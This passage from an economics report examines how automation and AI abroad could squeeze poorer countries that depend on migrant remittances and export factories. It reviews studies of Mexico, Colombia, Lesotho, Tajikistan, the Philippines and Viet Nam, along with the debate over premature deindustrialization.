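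The Iran war, which began in February 2026, threatened migrants in the Gulf more directly. According to the opinion article *Filipino migrant workers and the Iran war's impact* (Cepeda, 2026), the Philippines had brought home 10,446 people on chartered flights by June 17. This was a tiny share of the more than two million Filipinos working abroad. Cash remittances in April were still 2% higher than a year earlier, though this was the slowest growth in nearly four years.

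Jeremaiah Opiniano, who directs a migration research institute in Manila, told Cepeda that he suspected migrants were sending home their savings. If he was right, remittances would fall once the savings ran out. The payouts in Malawi also show that money from abroad can peak just after the jobs have gone.

Most migrants in the Gulf had good reason to stay. Cepeda interviewed a Filipino salesman in the United Arab Emirates who earned 50,000 pesos a month and sent 17,500 home. The Philippine government offered returning workers up to 20,000 pesos to start a business, equal to about five weeks of his remittances.

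### Do remittances hold countries back?

Some economists think remittances can trap a country in slow growth. If they are right, losing the money might do some good in the long run.

They give three main reasons. People who receive money from abroad may work less. Remittances also raise demand for things a country cannot import, such as houses and haircuts, so wages and prices rise and the currency gains value. Factories that export then find it harder to compete, a problem known as Dutch disease. Finally, families who pay for private schools and clinics have less reason to demand better public ones, and a government can put off reforms while remittances pay for imports and bring in sales tax.

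Chami, Ernst and colleagues (2018), economists from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the ILO and Duke University, compared many countries and found support for the first two arguments. *Are remittances good for labor markets in LICs, MICs and Fragile States?* reports that countries with higher remittances have fewer people in the labor force and more informal work. These countries also have more jobs in construction and real estate and fewer in manufacturing. Their unemployment and inequality are lower, but their wages and productivity grow more slowly.

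Research on whether remittances raise economic growth is inconclusive. A study of 84 countries by Barajas and colleagues found that remittances had, at best, no effect on growth, according to a review in *Relationship between Remittances and Macroeconomic Variables* (Bouoiyour, Selmi and Miftah, 2017). Other studies in the review found small positive effects. In 18 Latin American countries, for example, a 10% increase in remittances was associated with 0.15% higher GDP per person.

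Comparisons between countries can't easily show whether remittances harm an economy. If a country's factories close, unemployed workers go abroad and send money home. The country then has high remittances, slow growth and little manufacturing, even if the remittances did no harm. Migrants also tend to send more when their families are in trouble, which makes remittances look even more harmful.

Khanna and colleagues avoid this problem, because the exchange rates that favored some Philippine provinces were unrelated to how those provinces were doing. They found that domestic income rose and workers moved out of farming, the opposite of a trap. But their method, like the comparisons of places with more and fewer robots, cannot detect effects on the whole country, such as a peso too strong for exporters or a complacent government in Manila. The trap could therefore still exist nationally, although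 the gains in the provinces make it harder to believe that remittances do more harm than good.

Working less is not always harmful. In the Philippine families with the best exchange rates, children worked fewer hours and were more likely to be in school. Chami and colleagues found that wages grew faster and the labor force did not shrink in fragile states, which have weak governments or conflict. Several countries that depend heavily on remittances, such as Lebanon, are fragile states.

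### Would losing remittances force reform?

If remittances keep people from working and make exports expensive, losing that money should send people back to work and make exports cheaper. In the Philippine provinces that had sent entertainers to Japan, more people did look for work, but there weren't enough good jobs. Unemployment among women rose, many people found only temporary work, and incomes fell.

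A cheaper currency helps only if a country has something to export. Tajikistan's currency fell sharply in 2015, but its main exports were metals and cotton, industries that offer few jobs to the builders and drivers who work in Russia. The country remains one of the economies most dependent on remittances. However, the losses of 2009 and 2015 were temporary, so the government could wait for Russia to recover.

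Lesotho is a better test of whether falling remittances force a country to reform, because it could not wait for the mines to hire again. It developed a clothing industry, which grew quickly after the United States removed tariffs on African clothing in 2000. That was an American decision rather than a reform that falling remittances had forced on Lesotho. The factories also hired mostly women, so few former miners got the new jobs. More than three decades after the mines began to cut jobs, Lesotho still depends on remittances.

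Falling remittances may also hurt growth more than rising ones help it. Glytsos (2002) reached this conclusion after studying Egypt, Greece, Jordan, Morocco and Portugal, according to Bouoiyour and colleagues. One plausible reason is that a family can gradually add a room to its house while remittances arrive, but cannot get that money back when they stop. Governments also lose tax revenue just when more people need public schools and clinics.

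In these episodes, families had to adjust quickly, by working more or going back to farming. There is little sign that governments made better policy as a result, though this does not rule out that a loss could lead to reform.

### Temporary and permanent losses

Suppose a family receives $300 a month from abroad and has saved $1,800. Its savings could fully replace six months of lost remittances, but over ten years they would replace only $15 a month, or 5%. Migrants face the same limit when they send home their own savings, as some may have done in 2020 and 2026. So the small fall in remittances during the pandemic is not good evidence that remittances would survive automation.

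Employers also rehired migrants after the pandemic and after the Russian recession of 2009, because they still needed people to do the same work. But a builder in Moscow who buys machines during a recession will still have them when it ends, so he may not rehire as many workers.

Lesotho's experience most closely resembles what automation could do. South Africa's gold mines needed fewer and fewer manual workers, for economic reasons, and the decline was permanent. But the mines were producing less, whereas automation could create other jobs for migrants through the productivity effect. Automation could also be worse than the decline of the mines, because physical AI might eventually do many kinds of manual work. When the mines cut jobs, Basotho could still look for work in South African homes, farms and shops.

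Theoharides's evidence is the best guide to whether displaced migrants would find other work abroad. Japan closed one occupation, entertainment, to Filipinos while the rest of the world kept hiring them, but total migration still fell by more than the number of lost contracts. Taxi drivers or builders displaced by machines might do better if they have more schooling or experience than the entertainers had, but they would do worse if several destination countries automated the same jobs at about the same time.

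If automation lowered migrants' pay but left them employed, Tajikistan in 2015 would be a closer comparison. Tajik migrants kept working, but their wages bought less at home, and remittances took years to recover.

Automation would probably spread over years, like the job losses in the mines, rather than all at once, as in Malawi. A slow decline gives families more time to prepare, but governments and donors can overlook it more easily. Lesotho's remittances began to fall in 1988, according to African Arguments' *Why Lesotho's remittance 'safety net' was never really its own* (2026). Foreign aid did not change measurably until 1998, and donors may have been responding to that year's political crisis.

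## Robots in rich countries and factory jobs in exporting countries

Lesotho replaced some of its lost mining jobs with jobs sewing clothes for American shops. Mexico, Honduras and Bangladesh also send many workers abroad and have export factories, which offer an alternative to migrating. Industrial robots in rich countries could eliminate some of these factory jobs or create new ones, and economists who have studied the data disagree about which effect is larger.

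### Two opposite effects

Suppose a company in Ohio makes washing machines, each with $60 of Mexican parts. One part is a $20 pump that workers in Chihuahua assemble by hand. If the company buys robots that assemble the pump in Ohio for less, it buys only $40 of Mexican parts per machine. It would have to sell 50% more machines to buy as much from Mexico as before. But if the robots replace Americans who weld the casing, the machines get cheaper, the company sells more of them, and it buys more pumps from Chihuahua.

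Reshoring usually means moving production back to a firm's home country, as when an American firm moves pump production from Mexico to Ohio. Boix, González-Rostani and Owen (2026) use the word more broadly in *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production*. They also count shrinking orders and factories that American firms decide not to build in Mexico, because they can't separate these from factories that move. They report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $130,000 in 1995 to under $27,000 in 2017, which makes all three more likely.

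### Mexican exports from 2004 to 2014

*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) compares about 1,400 local labor markets in Mexico, using tax records of what each municipality exported and to which country. It calculates exposure to American robots much as Giesing did for German counties, but weights each industry by its share of the area's exports to the United States in 2004 instead of its share of local jobs. Its instrument is robot use in the same industries in Europe, which buys little from Mexico.

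One more robot per thousand American workers lowered the growth of an area's exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%, leaving those exports 6% to 7% lower at the end of the period than they would otherwise have been. The actual increase was only about half a robot per thousand workers, so the effect was about 3.3%. Exports per worker in the average area roughly tripled over the same period.

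*Are robots in Michigan destroying jobs in Chihuahua?*, the economists' summary published by Brookings, puts the loss at about $5 billion, while Mexico's exports to the United States rose from $155 billion to $295 billion. A 3.35% shortfall in the final year's exports would be closer to $10 billion, which is still small compared with the $140 billion increase.

Exports of parts and consumer goods fell short, but exports of raw materials and machinery did not. Leaving out the car industry doubles the estimate in a simpler version of the analysis. Artuc and colleagues suggest that Mexican car factories held up better because they had many robots of their own.

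### Why total employment did not change

American robots had no significant effect on wage employment in Mexico, either in total or in manufacturing. But the result for manufacturing conceals different effects in different areas, depending on how many jobs robots could do there. The published coefficients imply that one more American robot per thousand workers had this effect:

change in factory jobs, in percentage points of the population ≈ 0.10 − 0.50 × share of jobs robots could do

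In an average area, where the share was 0.41, factory employment fell by 0.11 percentage points. Employment fell by 0.31 points where the share was twice as high, and rose only where the share was below about 0.20. Firms in the areas that gained jobs may have had more skilled workers and invested in better equipment to cope with American competition. Areas exposed to American automation also imported more raw materials and parts from the United States, perhaps because robots had made these goods cheaper.

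Total wage employment did not fall measurably, even where factory jobs did. Some displaced workers may have found jobs in services, but modest job losses could also have gone undetected. Artuc and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,000 more local labor markets to detect an effect as large as the one they found for robots inside Mexico.

### Job losses in Mexico and Colombia

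*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) estimates that robots in the United States reduced employment in Mexico by about 270,000 jobs, or slightly more than one job for each robot installed. The estimate uses census data from 1990 to 2015 for 1,805 commuting zones. Low-educated machine operators lost the most. The effect appeared only after 2000, when robots became more common, and it remained when Faber controlled for Chinese competition and when he left out any single industry.

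The two studies probably get different results mainly because they measure exposure differently. Suppose two towns export only car parts, but export factories employ 30% of workers in the first town and 1% in the second. Artuc and colleagues give both towns the same exposure because the towns export the same goods. If robots reduced each town's exports and export jobs by 10%, the first would lose 3% of its jobs and the second 0.1%. Averaging many towns like the second with a few like the first makes it hard to find any effect on employment.

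Faber instead counted the workers in maquiladoras, factories that import parts duty-free and export the finished goods. By his measure, the first town is 30 times as exposed as the second. Only 251 of his zones had any exposure, because most had no maquiladoras in 1990. This makes his method better for finding job losses. The tax records are a better source on exports to the United States, because Faber's local export data did not show where the goods went.

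The figure of 270,000 is less certain than the finding that exposed areas lost jobs. To get a national total, Faber had to assume that robots did little to help the rest of Mexico, for example through cheaper goods.

*U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler et al., 2021) used social security records to follow individual Colombian workers from 2011 to 2016. Colombia had only 124 industrial robots of its own in 2016, so they could hardly have affected the results. In sectors where American firms used many robots, Colombian workers were more likely to lose their jobs and earned less. An increase in exposure to American robots from the level of one of the least exposed towns to that of one of the most exposed would lower wages by about 1.9% and the chance of having a formal job by 0.2%. The losses were larger in areas that had exported more to the United States.

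However, Kugler and colleagues found no significant effect on local labor markets as a whole. The industries with the most robots are small in Colombia, where car factories employed 0.18% of formal workers and electronics factories employed 0.28%. Other firms may also have benefited from cheaper American inputs. The records do not cover informal work, so a laid-off machinist who now sells fruit no longer appears in them.

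| Study | Country and years | Measure of exposure | Effect of American robots on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artuc and colleagues | Mexico, 2004–2014 | What each area exports | None overall; factory jobs fell where robots could do more of them |
| Faber | Mexico, 1990–2015 | Jobs in export factories | About 270,000 fewer |
| Kugler and colleagues | Colombia, 2011–2016 | Each sector's share of local jobs | Losses in exposed sectors, none for whole areas |

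### Newer studies of Mexico

Two later studies also found that American robots reduced employment in exposed parts of Mexico. Boix and colleagues, who mainly studied crime and elections, found lower wages as well. *Automation, Economic Shocks, and Infant Mortality* (Diaz-Gutierrez, 2025) found that infant mortality rose by 1.2% to 1.3% with an average increase in American robots, mainly among children of women without health insurance. Both studies build on methods like Faber's, so they are not fully independent confirmation of his result.

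Studies differ on who lost the jobs. Diaz-Gutierrez found losses mainly among low-skilled women and no significant effect on men, whereas Faber found a larger effect on men. Women held more than half of maquiladora jobs in 1990, which makes large losses among women plausible but does not explain why two studies of the same country and technology had different results.

The number of American robots has kept growing, from about 234,000 in 2015 to 381,964 in the count that Boix and colleagues cite. If Faber's ratio still held, Mexico would have lost about 170,000 more jobs to the additional robots. The ratio may well have changed, because American tariffs on Chinese goods have since given firms a new reason to buy from Mexico.

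### How much production has moved back

Well-known examples of reshoring involve few jobs. In 2016 the packaging company Group Phoenix moved 145 jobs from Colombia to Virginia, according to Kugler and colleagues. It invested $48.7 million, or about $336,000 per job. Faber cites Adidas, which opened two highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States. They employed about 160 people, compared with more than 1,000 at a typical shoe factory in a low-wage country. Adidas soon closed both and took some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia.

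In surveys reviewed by Artuc and colleagues, about 4% of firms in several European countries moved some work home between 2010 and 2012, while moves abroad remained more common. They also cite De Backer and colleagues, who linked robots to slower offshoring from 2010 to 2014 but found no sign that robots brought existing jobs home. An exporting country may therefore lose mostly jobs it would otherwise have gained, which is easy to miss because nobody is laid off.

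### When robots lead to more imports

Studies covering many countries are more encouraging for exporters. *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers, 2020) models production in two stages, parts and finished goods. In this model, robots both raise and lower imports, and the model alone does not show which effect is larger.

The three economists then used trade data to estimate that 10% more robots in an industry in a rich country raised its imports from poorer countries by 6.1% and its exports to them by 11.8%. Most of the increase in imports was in parts and components, as the model predicts.

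The economists describe this as a 5.7% fall in net imports, but that figure is the difference between the two percentages, and the change in dollars depends on how much each side sold at first. If each side had sold the other $100 million, the poorer countries would now sell $106.1 million and buy $111.8 million. Their parts factories would have more orders, while their producers of finished goods would face more competition. In the economists' simulations, which don't allow workers to move abroad, wages in poorer countries can rise as a result.

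Firm-level data support the idea that robots increase demand for foreign parts. Cilekoglu, Moreno Serrano and Ramos Lobo (2024), in *The Impact of Robot Adoption on Global Sourcing*, found that robots led Spanish manufacturers to buy more parts and materials from foreign suppliers between 2006 and 2016, but not from Spanish ones. An earlier version of the paper found an increase for both, so the result for foreign suppliers is more reliable. Those suppliers could be in rich countries such as Germany, but Stapleton and Webb, whose work Kugler and colleagues summarize, found that robots also increased Spanish firms' imports from developing countries.

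However, a firm that buys robots may grow by taking customers from a competitor that has no robots. If the competitor then cancels its orders from Morocco, total imports could fall even though the firm with robots imports more.

These results are compatible with the losses in Mexico. Faber notes that in an earlier version of the trade study, robots did not raise US imports from developing countries. Much of Mexico's export work was assembly, which robots can do. A country that supplies parts robots can't make cheaply would be more likely to gain. The Mexican studies also compare areas with one another, so they miss any benefit that the whole country shared.

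Exporting countries can use robots too. In Viet Nam, the number of robots per factory worker grew more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2022. *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026) compares Vietnamese districts from 2014 to 2020. One more robot per thousand workers raised a district's employment by 6% to 9% and wages by 2% to 4%, largely because its factories could export more, but low-skilled workers lost formal jobs. In Mexico, Artuc and colleagues found that robots installed within the country moved people from wage jobs into informal work.

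None of these studies is about an economy that depends on remittances as heavily as Honduras or Tajikistan. Honduras exports a lot of clothing, but American textile factories had very few robots in the period Kugler and colleagues studied, so those robots probably did little harm to Honduran clothing workers. Tajikistan has few export factories to lose and might even gain, since Boix and colleagues cite evidence that foreign robots increase demand for metals and other raw materials. Jobs in Russia matter far more to Tajik families than either of these effects.

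### Did the workers emigrate?

If people who lost factory jobs went abroad, remittances might partly replace the lost wages. It is unclear from studies of American robots whether people did leave. Artuc and colleagues found no significant effect on net migration into or out of Mexican areas. Faber found that one more unit of exposure reduced the growth of the working-age population by 3.4% per decade and employment growth by 4.6%. At average exposure (0.30), the effect on population would be about 1%.

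Taken at face value, Faber's estimates suggest that people responded strongly to the loss of jobs, but the effect on population becomes small and statistically uncertain once he allows each area its own trend. Any fall in population could also mean that fewer people moved in or that residents left for other parts of Mexico, and his data can't separate these from emigration to the United States.

The closest direct evidence concerns Chinese competition, which also eliminated factory jobs in Mexico. Majlesi and Narciso (2018), in *International Import Competition and the Decision to Migrate*, found that people in the municipalities most exposed to Chinese imports were more likely to move within Mexico but less likely to go to the United States. The decline was among people with little education and low incomes, who could no longer afford the journey. Majlesi and Narciso found no sign that weaker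 American demand for Mexican workers explained the decline.

Losing a job can keep someone from migrating by making it harder to save for the journey. If the journey costs $8,000, a factory worker who saves $200 a month can leave after 40 months. If she loses her job and can save only $50 a month as a street vendor, she needs more than 13 years. Filipino families seem to have faced the same problem after Japan shut out Filipino entertainers.

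Robots may affect migration as Chinese imports do, since both reduce factory workers' incomes. Low-skilled Vietnamese workers displaced by robots also moved to other districts, though Arias and colleagues did not study emigration. Lost export jobs could therefore make more people want to emigrate but leave fewer able to pay for it. Only families with a relative already abroad could ask for more remittances.

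Boix and colleagues argue that leaving is even harder when destination countries automate or tighten immigration rules at the same time, but they did not measure migration. Immigration rules have probably been the larger obstacle so far, since studies in the United States found no clear drop in arrivals from abroad in places that adopted more robots.

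## Premature deindustrialization: the evidence and the dispute

In many poorer countries, manufacturing's share of jobs or output has started to fall at lower incomes, and from lower peaks, than in countries that industrialized earlier. Economists call this premature deindustrialization, and they disagree about how widespread it is and what causes it. Robots in rich countries are one possible cause, but the decline began before most of those robots existed.

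### Why factories mattered

A clothing factory can hire hundreds of people with little schooling, train them in weeks, and use machines already developed in richer countries. It can sell to the whole world, so unlike a barbershop, it can keep growing even if its neighbors are too poor to buy what it makes. According to VoxDevLit, a series of research reviews, this combination is why industry was central to earlier growth. People who moved from a farm to a factory usually produced much more, and productivity in formal factories tended to catch up with that of rich countries even where the rest of the economy did not.

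Factory jobs were also the usual way countries stopped needing to send workers abroad. South Korea sent miners and nurses to West Germany in the 1960s and 1970s, and later builders to the Gulf, but now recruits factory workers from Nepal and Viet Nam. Italy and Spain also went from sending migrants to receiving them. In *Heterogeneous Paths of Industrialization*, Huneeus and Rogerson (2020) calculated each country's peak share of workers employed in industry, which includes mining, construction and utilities as well as manufacturing. The peak was 34% in South Korea, 35% in Spain and 39% in Italy, but 17% in the Philippines, which still has millions of people working abroad.

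### Lower peaks at lower incomes

The best-known evidence comes from *Premature Deindustrialization* (2015), by the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, which used data on 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012. As a country gets richer, manufacturing's share of jobs first rises, because people leave farming, and later falls, because they spend more on services and factories need fewer workers. Over the whole period, the share typically peaked at almost 20%, when GDP per person was around $5,500 in 1990 prices.

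A country with few factory jobs may therefore simply be at an early or late stage of this process. To find out whether anything else had changed, Rodrik estimated an equation of this form:

manufacturing's share of jobs = country effect + period effect + a × ln(y) + b × (ln y)² + population terms

Here y is GDP per person, and the country effect captures lasting features such as geography. The period effect measures how much higher or lower the share was in a given decade than in the 1950s, for the same country at the same income and population. This effect was −2.9 percentage points in the 1960s, −6.6 in the 1980s and −11.7 after 2000. If only the stage of development mattered, the period effects would all be close to zero.

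The regions differ greatly. The table shows period effects in percentage points, measured from the 1950s, or from the 1960s for Africa.

| Region | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | Since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | −2.1 | −5.2 | −7.2 | −9.6 |
| Latin America | −5.0 | −7.9 | −9.6 | −13.1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −0.3 | −2.1 | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Asia | +1.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 | +0.4 |

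None of the Asian figures is statistically different from zero. Asia was the one region that avoided the decline.

In another version of the equation, Rodrik let the relationship with income change after 1990. Before then, manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at 21.5%, when income was $12,088. Afterwards it peaked at 18.9%, when income was $4,447. The peak fell fairly little, but countries reached it at about a third of the earlier income. Either dollar figure could be off by around 10%, because both match points on the income scale of Rodrik's charts, where each point is about 22% above the last.

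### How a country imports deindustrialization

In a large economy that trades little, better machines can reduce factory employment. If factories need half as many workers per refrigerator, refrigerators get cheaper and families buy more, but not twice as many, so output rises while jobs fall. This fits rich countries fairly well, since their factories lost many workers but kept up their output.

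Rodrik argues that it can't explain what happened in most poorer countries, which are too small to affect world prices. A Honduran factory that becomes more productive can sell more shirts abroad at the going price, so it should hire people. In his model of a small open economy, manufacturing's share of jobs rises or falls with the sum

p + m − n

where p is the growth in the world price of manufactured goods relative to everything else, m is productivity growth in the country's own factories, and n is productivity growth in the rest of its economy.

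Suppose better machines in Japan and Germany make manufactured goods 3% cheaper each year, so p is −3. In a country where productivity grows by 2% a year in factories and 1% elsewhere, the sum is −3 + 2 − 1 = −2, and workers leave manufacturing even though the country's own factories have bought no robots. If factory productivity grew by 5% a year instead, the sum would be +1 and manufacturing would expand. Poorer countries in effect import deindustrialization unless their factories improve fast enough.

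The model also predicts which causes reduce jobs, output or both.

| Cause | Large economy with little trade | Small open economy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth in the country's own factories | Fewer jobs, more output | More jobs and output |
| Cheaper goods from abroad or more imports | Fewer jobs, less output | Fewer jobs, less output |
| Domestic buyers switch to services | Fewer jobs, less output | No change, because factories can export |

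In the table, "jobs" and "output" mean manufacturing's shares of total employment and total output. After allowing for income and population, manufacturing's share of output at constant prices in Latin America has been 10.1 percentage points lower since 2000 than in the 1950s. In sub-Saharan Africa excluding Mauritius, the corresponding fall from the 1960s was 4.2 points. Because output fell along with jobs, Rodrik concludes that trade reduced manufacturing there more than domestic technology did. But p can fall because of robots in Japan, low wages in China or better management anywhere, and we can't distinguish these causes using manufacturing shares alone.

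### Did factory jobs disappear or move?

Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets (2016), in *The importance of manufacturing in economic development*, accept that manufacturing's share has fallen in the average developing country since about 1990, but dispute that manufacturing as a whole has become less important. Across all developing countries combined, manufacturing's share of output had not fallen since the early 1990s, and its share of jobs had risen. Its share of jobs worldwide had hardly changed since 1970.

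Both findings can be true because an average of countries gives Lesotho the same weight as China. Suppose one country has a billion workers and nine others have 20 million each. Manufacturing's share of jobs rises from 12% to 16% in the large country and falls from 15% to 10% in each small one. The average of the ten countries' shares falls from 14.7% to 10.6%, but manufacturing's share of their combined jobs rises from 12.5% to 15.1%.

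Haraguchi and colleagues found that manufacturing output had become more concentrated in a few developing countries since 1990. They concluded that the others had failed to develop their industries, and that the opportunity to do so still exists. To support this, they examined developing countries with more than a million people that grew by at least 7% a year for 25 years. Manufacturing was the fastest-growing sector in six of the eight cases before 1990 and in six of the eight after. This shows that very fast growth still usually involves manufacturing, but not that a country starting today could grow that fast. Lautier (2024), in *Manufacturing still matters for developing countries*, re-examined the question using a new database of world manufacturing.

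For a remittance-dependent economy, the average is more relevant. A Nepali worker gains little from factory growth in Guangdong, because China admits very few foreign laborers. If factory jobs move to a country that doesn't admit foreign workers, Nepalis lose access to them, just as they would if the jobs were automated.

### The recovery in Africa and Asia

Rodrik's data end around 2012. *A manufacturing renaissance?* (Kruse, Mensah and colleagues, 2021) presents a new database covering 51 economies, mostly developing ones, from 1990 to 2018. The data show that deindustrialization was widespread until the early 2000s and then reversed in many places.

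| Manufacturing's share of jobs | 1990 | 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing Asia | 10.0% | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 15.9% | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Latin America | 14.1% | 11.0% | 10.3% |

Kruse and colleagues found that, after controlling for income and population and excluding Mauritius, the African share was 1.9 points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s. That would reverse more than half of the 3.5-point decline Rodrik had found.

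However, the recovery disappeared when Kruse and colleagues used only the countries in Rodrik's data. The underlying figures are also uncertain. In Ethiopia, estimates of annual growth in manufacturing jobs range from 2.7% to 15.3% across official surveys covering various years between 2005 and 2015, partly because the surveys include different kinds of firms.

Kruse and colleagues found that the growth in African manufacturing jobs was mainly in small, unregistered firms that made goods for local customers. Productivity in African manufacturing grew by only 0.1% a year in the 2010s, and manufacturing's share of output at constant prices kept falling. A tailor with two assistants counts as manufacturing, but he doesn't export, and his assistants may earn little more than they would in a market stall. Such jobs are unlikely to keep many people from going to the Gulf for work.

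In *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle*, Diao, Ellis and colleagues (2024) examined records of individual manufacturing firms in Tanzania and Ethiopia. Larger firms became more productive but added few workers, while small ones hired people without becoming much more productive. In Taiwan and Viet Nam, by contrast, employment in formal factories rose sharply when growth accelerated.

One reason may be how much machinery the firms use. The larger, most productive Ethiopian and Tanzanian firms used about as much capital per worker as Czech firms, or more, although the Czech Republic is around 20 times as rich. Diao and colleagues suggest that the firms need this equipment to compete with foreign producers, even though it was designed for places where labor is expensive. In Viet Nam, large foreign clothing firms that arrived after 2014 had four to five times as much capital per worker as those that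 arrived earlier.

If they are right, poorer countries import automation through the machines they buy as well as through lower prices. They offer this as a possible explanation and have no natural experiment to test it. McMillan and Zeufack (2022), in *Labor Productivity Growth and Industrialization in Africa*, point to another reason for the small number of jobs. Many of Africa's large manufacturers process natural resources, which takes a lot of equipment and few people in any country.

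### How much is due to automation?

*Premature Deindustrialization and Industry Polarization* (Sposi, Yi and Zhang, 2025) is the most careful attempt to separate the causes. It fits a model of world trade to 28 countries from 1971 to 2011, then removes one cause at a time. In the data, manufacturing's share of output peaked 3.5 percentage points lower after 1990 than before, and the model reproduces 2.6 points of this drop.

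With all trade shut off in the model, 60% of the 2.6-point decline remained. That part came mainly from faster productivity growth in manufacturing than in services. Goods got cheaper, but people did not buy enough more of them to offset the lower prices, so manufacturing's share of spending fell. The other 40% came from trade and uneven productivity growth together, because trade spreads price declines across countries and lets some of them specialize in goods. In the model, trade without uneven productivity growth caused no premature deindustrialization.

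The 60% is a share of the decline that the model reproduces, equal to about 45% of the actual decline (0.6 × 2.6 / 3.5). It covers every source of higher productivity, including better materials, larger factories, computers and industrial robots. Robots were probably a small part of it for most of the period. Generative AI and physical AI played no part, as the data end in 2011.

Trade matters more for the differences between countries. From 1990 to 2011, manufacturing's share of output rose by 3.7 percentage points in China and fell by 4 points in India. In Sposi and colleagues' model, the gap between the two countries in 2011 is 18.7 points with trade and 10.6 points without it. India specialized in services and bought goods from abroad, while China did the opposite. Sposi and colleagues attribute the whole increase in differences between countries' manufacturing shares to trade.

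Chinese competition therefore helps to explain which countries lost factories, but it came too late to explain the whole decline. Latin America had lost 9.6 of the 13.1 points by the 1990s, before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Robots were also still rare in most industries then. Many Latin American factories had developed behind high tariffs in the 1950s and 1960s, and some could not survive once governments let in imports. Measuring from the 1950s may exaggerate the region's loss, because some of those jobs existed only because of protection.

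Changing demand is hard to separate from technology, because cheaper goods and higher incomes both reduce the share of spending that goes to manufactured goods. In Rodrik's model, a shift in demand matters to a small country only if it happens worldwide, because a worldwide shift lowers the price that every exporter receives.

Huneeus and Rogerson instead attribute premature deindustrialization to slow productivity growth in farming. When farming becomes more productive, fewer people can feed a country and the rest look for other work. Meanwhile, rising productivity outside farming moves workers from industry to services. If farming improves slowly, people leave it so late that many go straight into services, and industry's share peaks early and at a low level. In the Philippines, it peaked when 59% of workers had left farming, compared with 82% in South Korea.

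In their simulations, differences in farm productivity growth account for a large part of the differences between countries' peaks. Their model has no trade, a serious omission for countries as open as Malaysia or Taiwan. But it suggests that a government worried about factory jobs could help by improving seeds and irrigation, regardless of automation abroad.

These explanations conflict less than they appear to. Rodrik agrees with Sposi and colleagues that productivity growth in some countries lowers prices in others. A country with slow progress in farming will also find it harder to build factories that can compete at those prices.

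### Cheaper robots and AI

By 2026 Rodrik had become more pessimistic about factories. In *How I became a manufacturing skeptic*, published in Social Europe, he argues that competing with China takes skills and technology that poor countries lack because they are poor. Poor countries that do bring more people into manufacturing, such as Ethiopia, do so mostly through small informal firms, and productivity suffers. In *Rethinking Development*, Hanson, Rodrik and Sandhu (2026) conclude that governments should concentrate on raising productivity in service jobs that cater to local customers and don't require a college degree.

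This advice has a weakness in an economy that depends on remittances. Shops, restaurants and builders in Honduras can grow only if Hondurans have money to spend, and much of that money comes from relatives in the United States. If automation reduced remittances, local services would lose customers just when more people needed jobs in them.

Venkatesan (2026) replies in *The real choice confronting developing countries* that Rodrik overlooks the productivity gains AI could bring. Generative AI could plausibly help a small workshop with design, bookkeeping or repairs, and low productivity in small firms is the main weakness of Africa's recovery. With these gains, a workshop that can export could hire more people, but one that sells only to its village might need fewer.

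Physical AI could have a larger effect on factory jobs. Ordinary industrial robots suit car plants better than clothing factories, where workers handle limp fabric. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a wide-ranging review, predicts that robots with AI will spread to less orderly work, such as food processing. If these robots could sew cheaply, clothing prices would fall, putting pressure on one of the last big industries that hire many people with little schooling.

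The same review also describes a more hopeful result from Japan. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that adopted them, because those industries became more productive and sold more. By Rodrik's reasoning, this mainly benefits countries that have the robots. Extra Japanese output lowers prices for everyone, so a factory in another country that could not afford the robots might have to cut jobs.

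Other recent writers go further. The Council on Foreign Relations' November 2026 report, *The End of Convergence*, warns that many poorer countries no longer have a clear way to industrialize. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* argues that AI could close off both manufacturing and digital services to countries that develop late. The job data are too old to test these forecasts, since the series that Kruse and colleagues used stops in 2018, before generative or physical AI came into wide use.

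### Losing both routes

Workers in a poor country can earn more by migrating to where the capital is, or by working in export factories when capital comes to them. A country that loses one route can try to rely on the other. FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026) proposes something close to this. It says labor-intensive manufacturing is finished as a path to development, and counts on remittances from workers overseas as one of the main sources of foreign exchange. The plan would fail if physical AI also replaced those workers.

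Factories would take a long time to absorb returning migrants. Suppose the country in the first section's example, with a million migrants, has five million workers at home, 8% of them in manufacturing. Automation abroad then sends 200,000 migrants home. To employ them all, factories would have to grow from 400,000 workers to 600,000, which would be about 11.5% of the larger workforce. In sub-Saharan Africa, manufacturing's share rose by 1.2 points in eight years. At that pace, the increase of 3.5 points would take more than 23 years.

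A loss of remittances tends to lower wages and weaken the currency, which would help exporters. But Diao and colleagues argue that cheap labor is no longer enough for success even in clothing. If robots were lowering world prices at the same time, wages might have to fall a long way before any factory opened.

Ordinary robots can replace factory workers but not builders or maids, so it would take a second kind of machine to automate migrant jobs abroad as well as factory jobs at home. There is no known case so far of a country losing both in this way.

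| Country | Work abroad | Factory work at home |
|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | Lost most mining jobs from the late 1980s | Grew through clothing exports; new American tariffs led to layoffs in 2025 |
| Tajikistan | Recovered after 2009 and 2015, but Russian rules are now stricter | Much of the Soviet-era industry collapsed in the 1990s |
| Philippines | Millions of workers abroad | Industry never employed more than about 17% of workers |
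| Bangladesh | Millions of workers abroad | Share of jobs has grown since 2000 |

Lesotho comes closest. Kruse, Mensah and colleagues, in *Are we witnessing a manufacturing renaissance in Africa?*, include it among the countries where manufacturing recovered, so for many years the factory route was opening while the mines closed. The recent troubles in its clothing industry come from trade policy rather than machines. Bangladesh is the clearest example of a country keeping both routes open, though its clothing manufacturers have been buying more equipment per worker.

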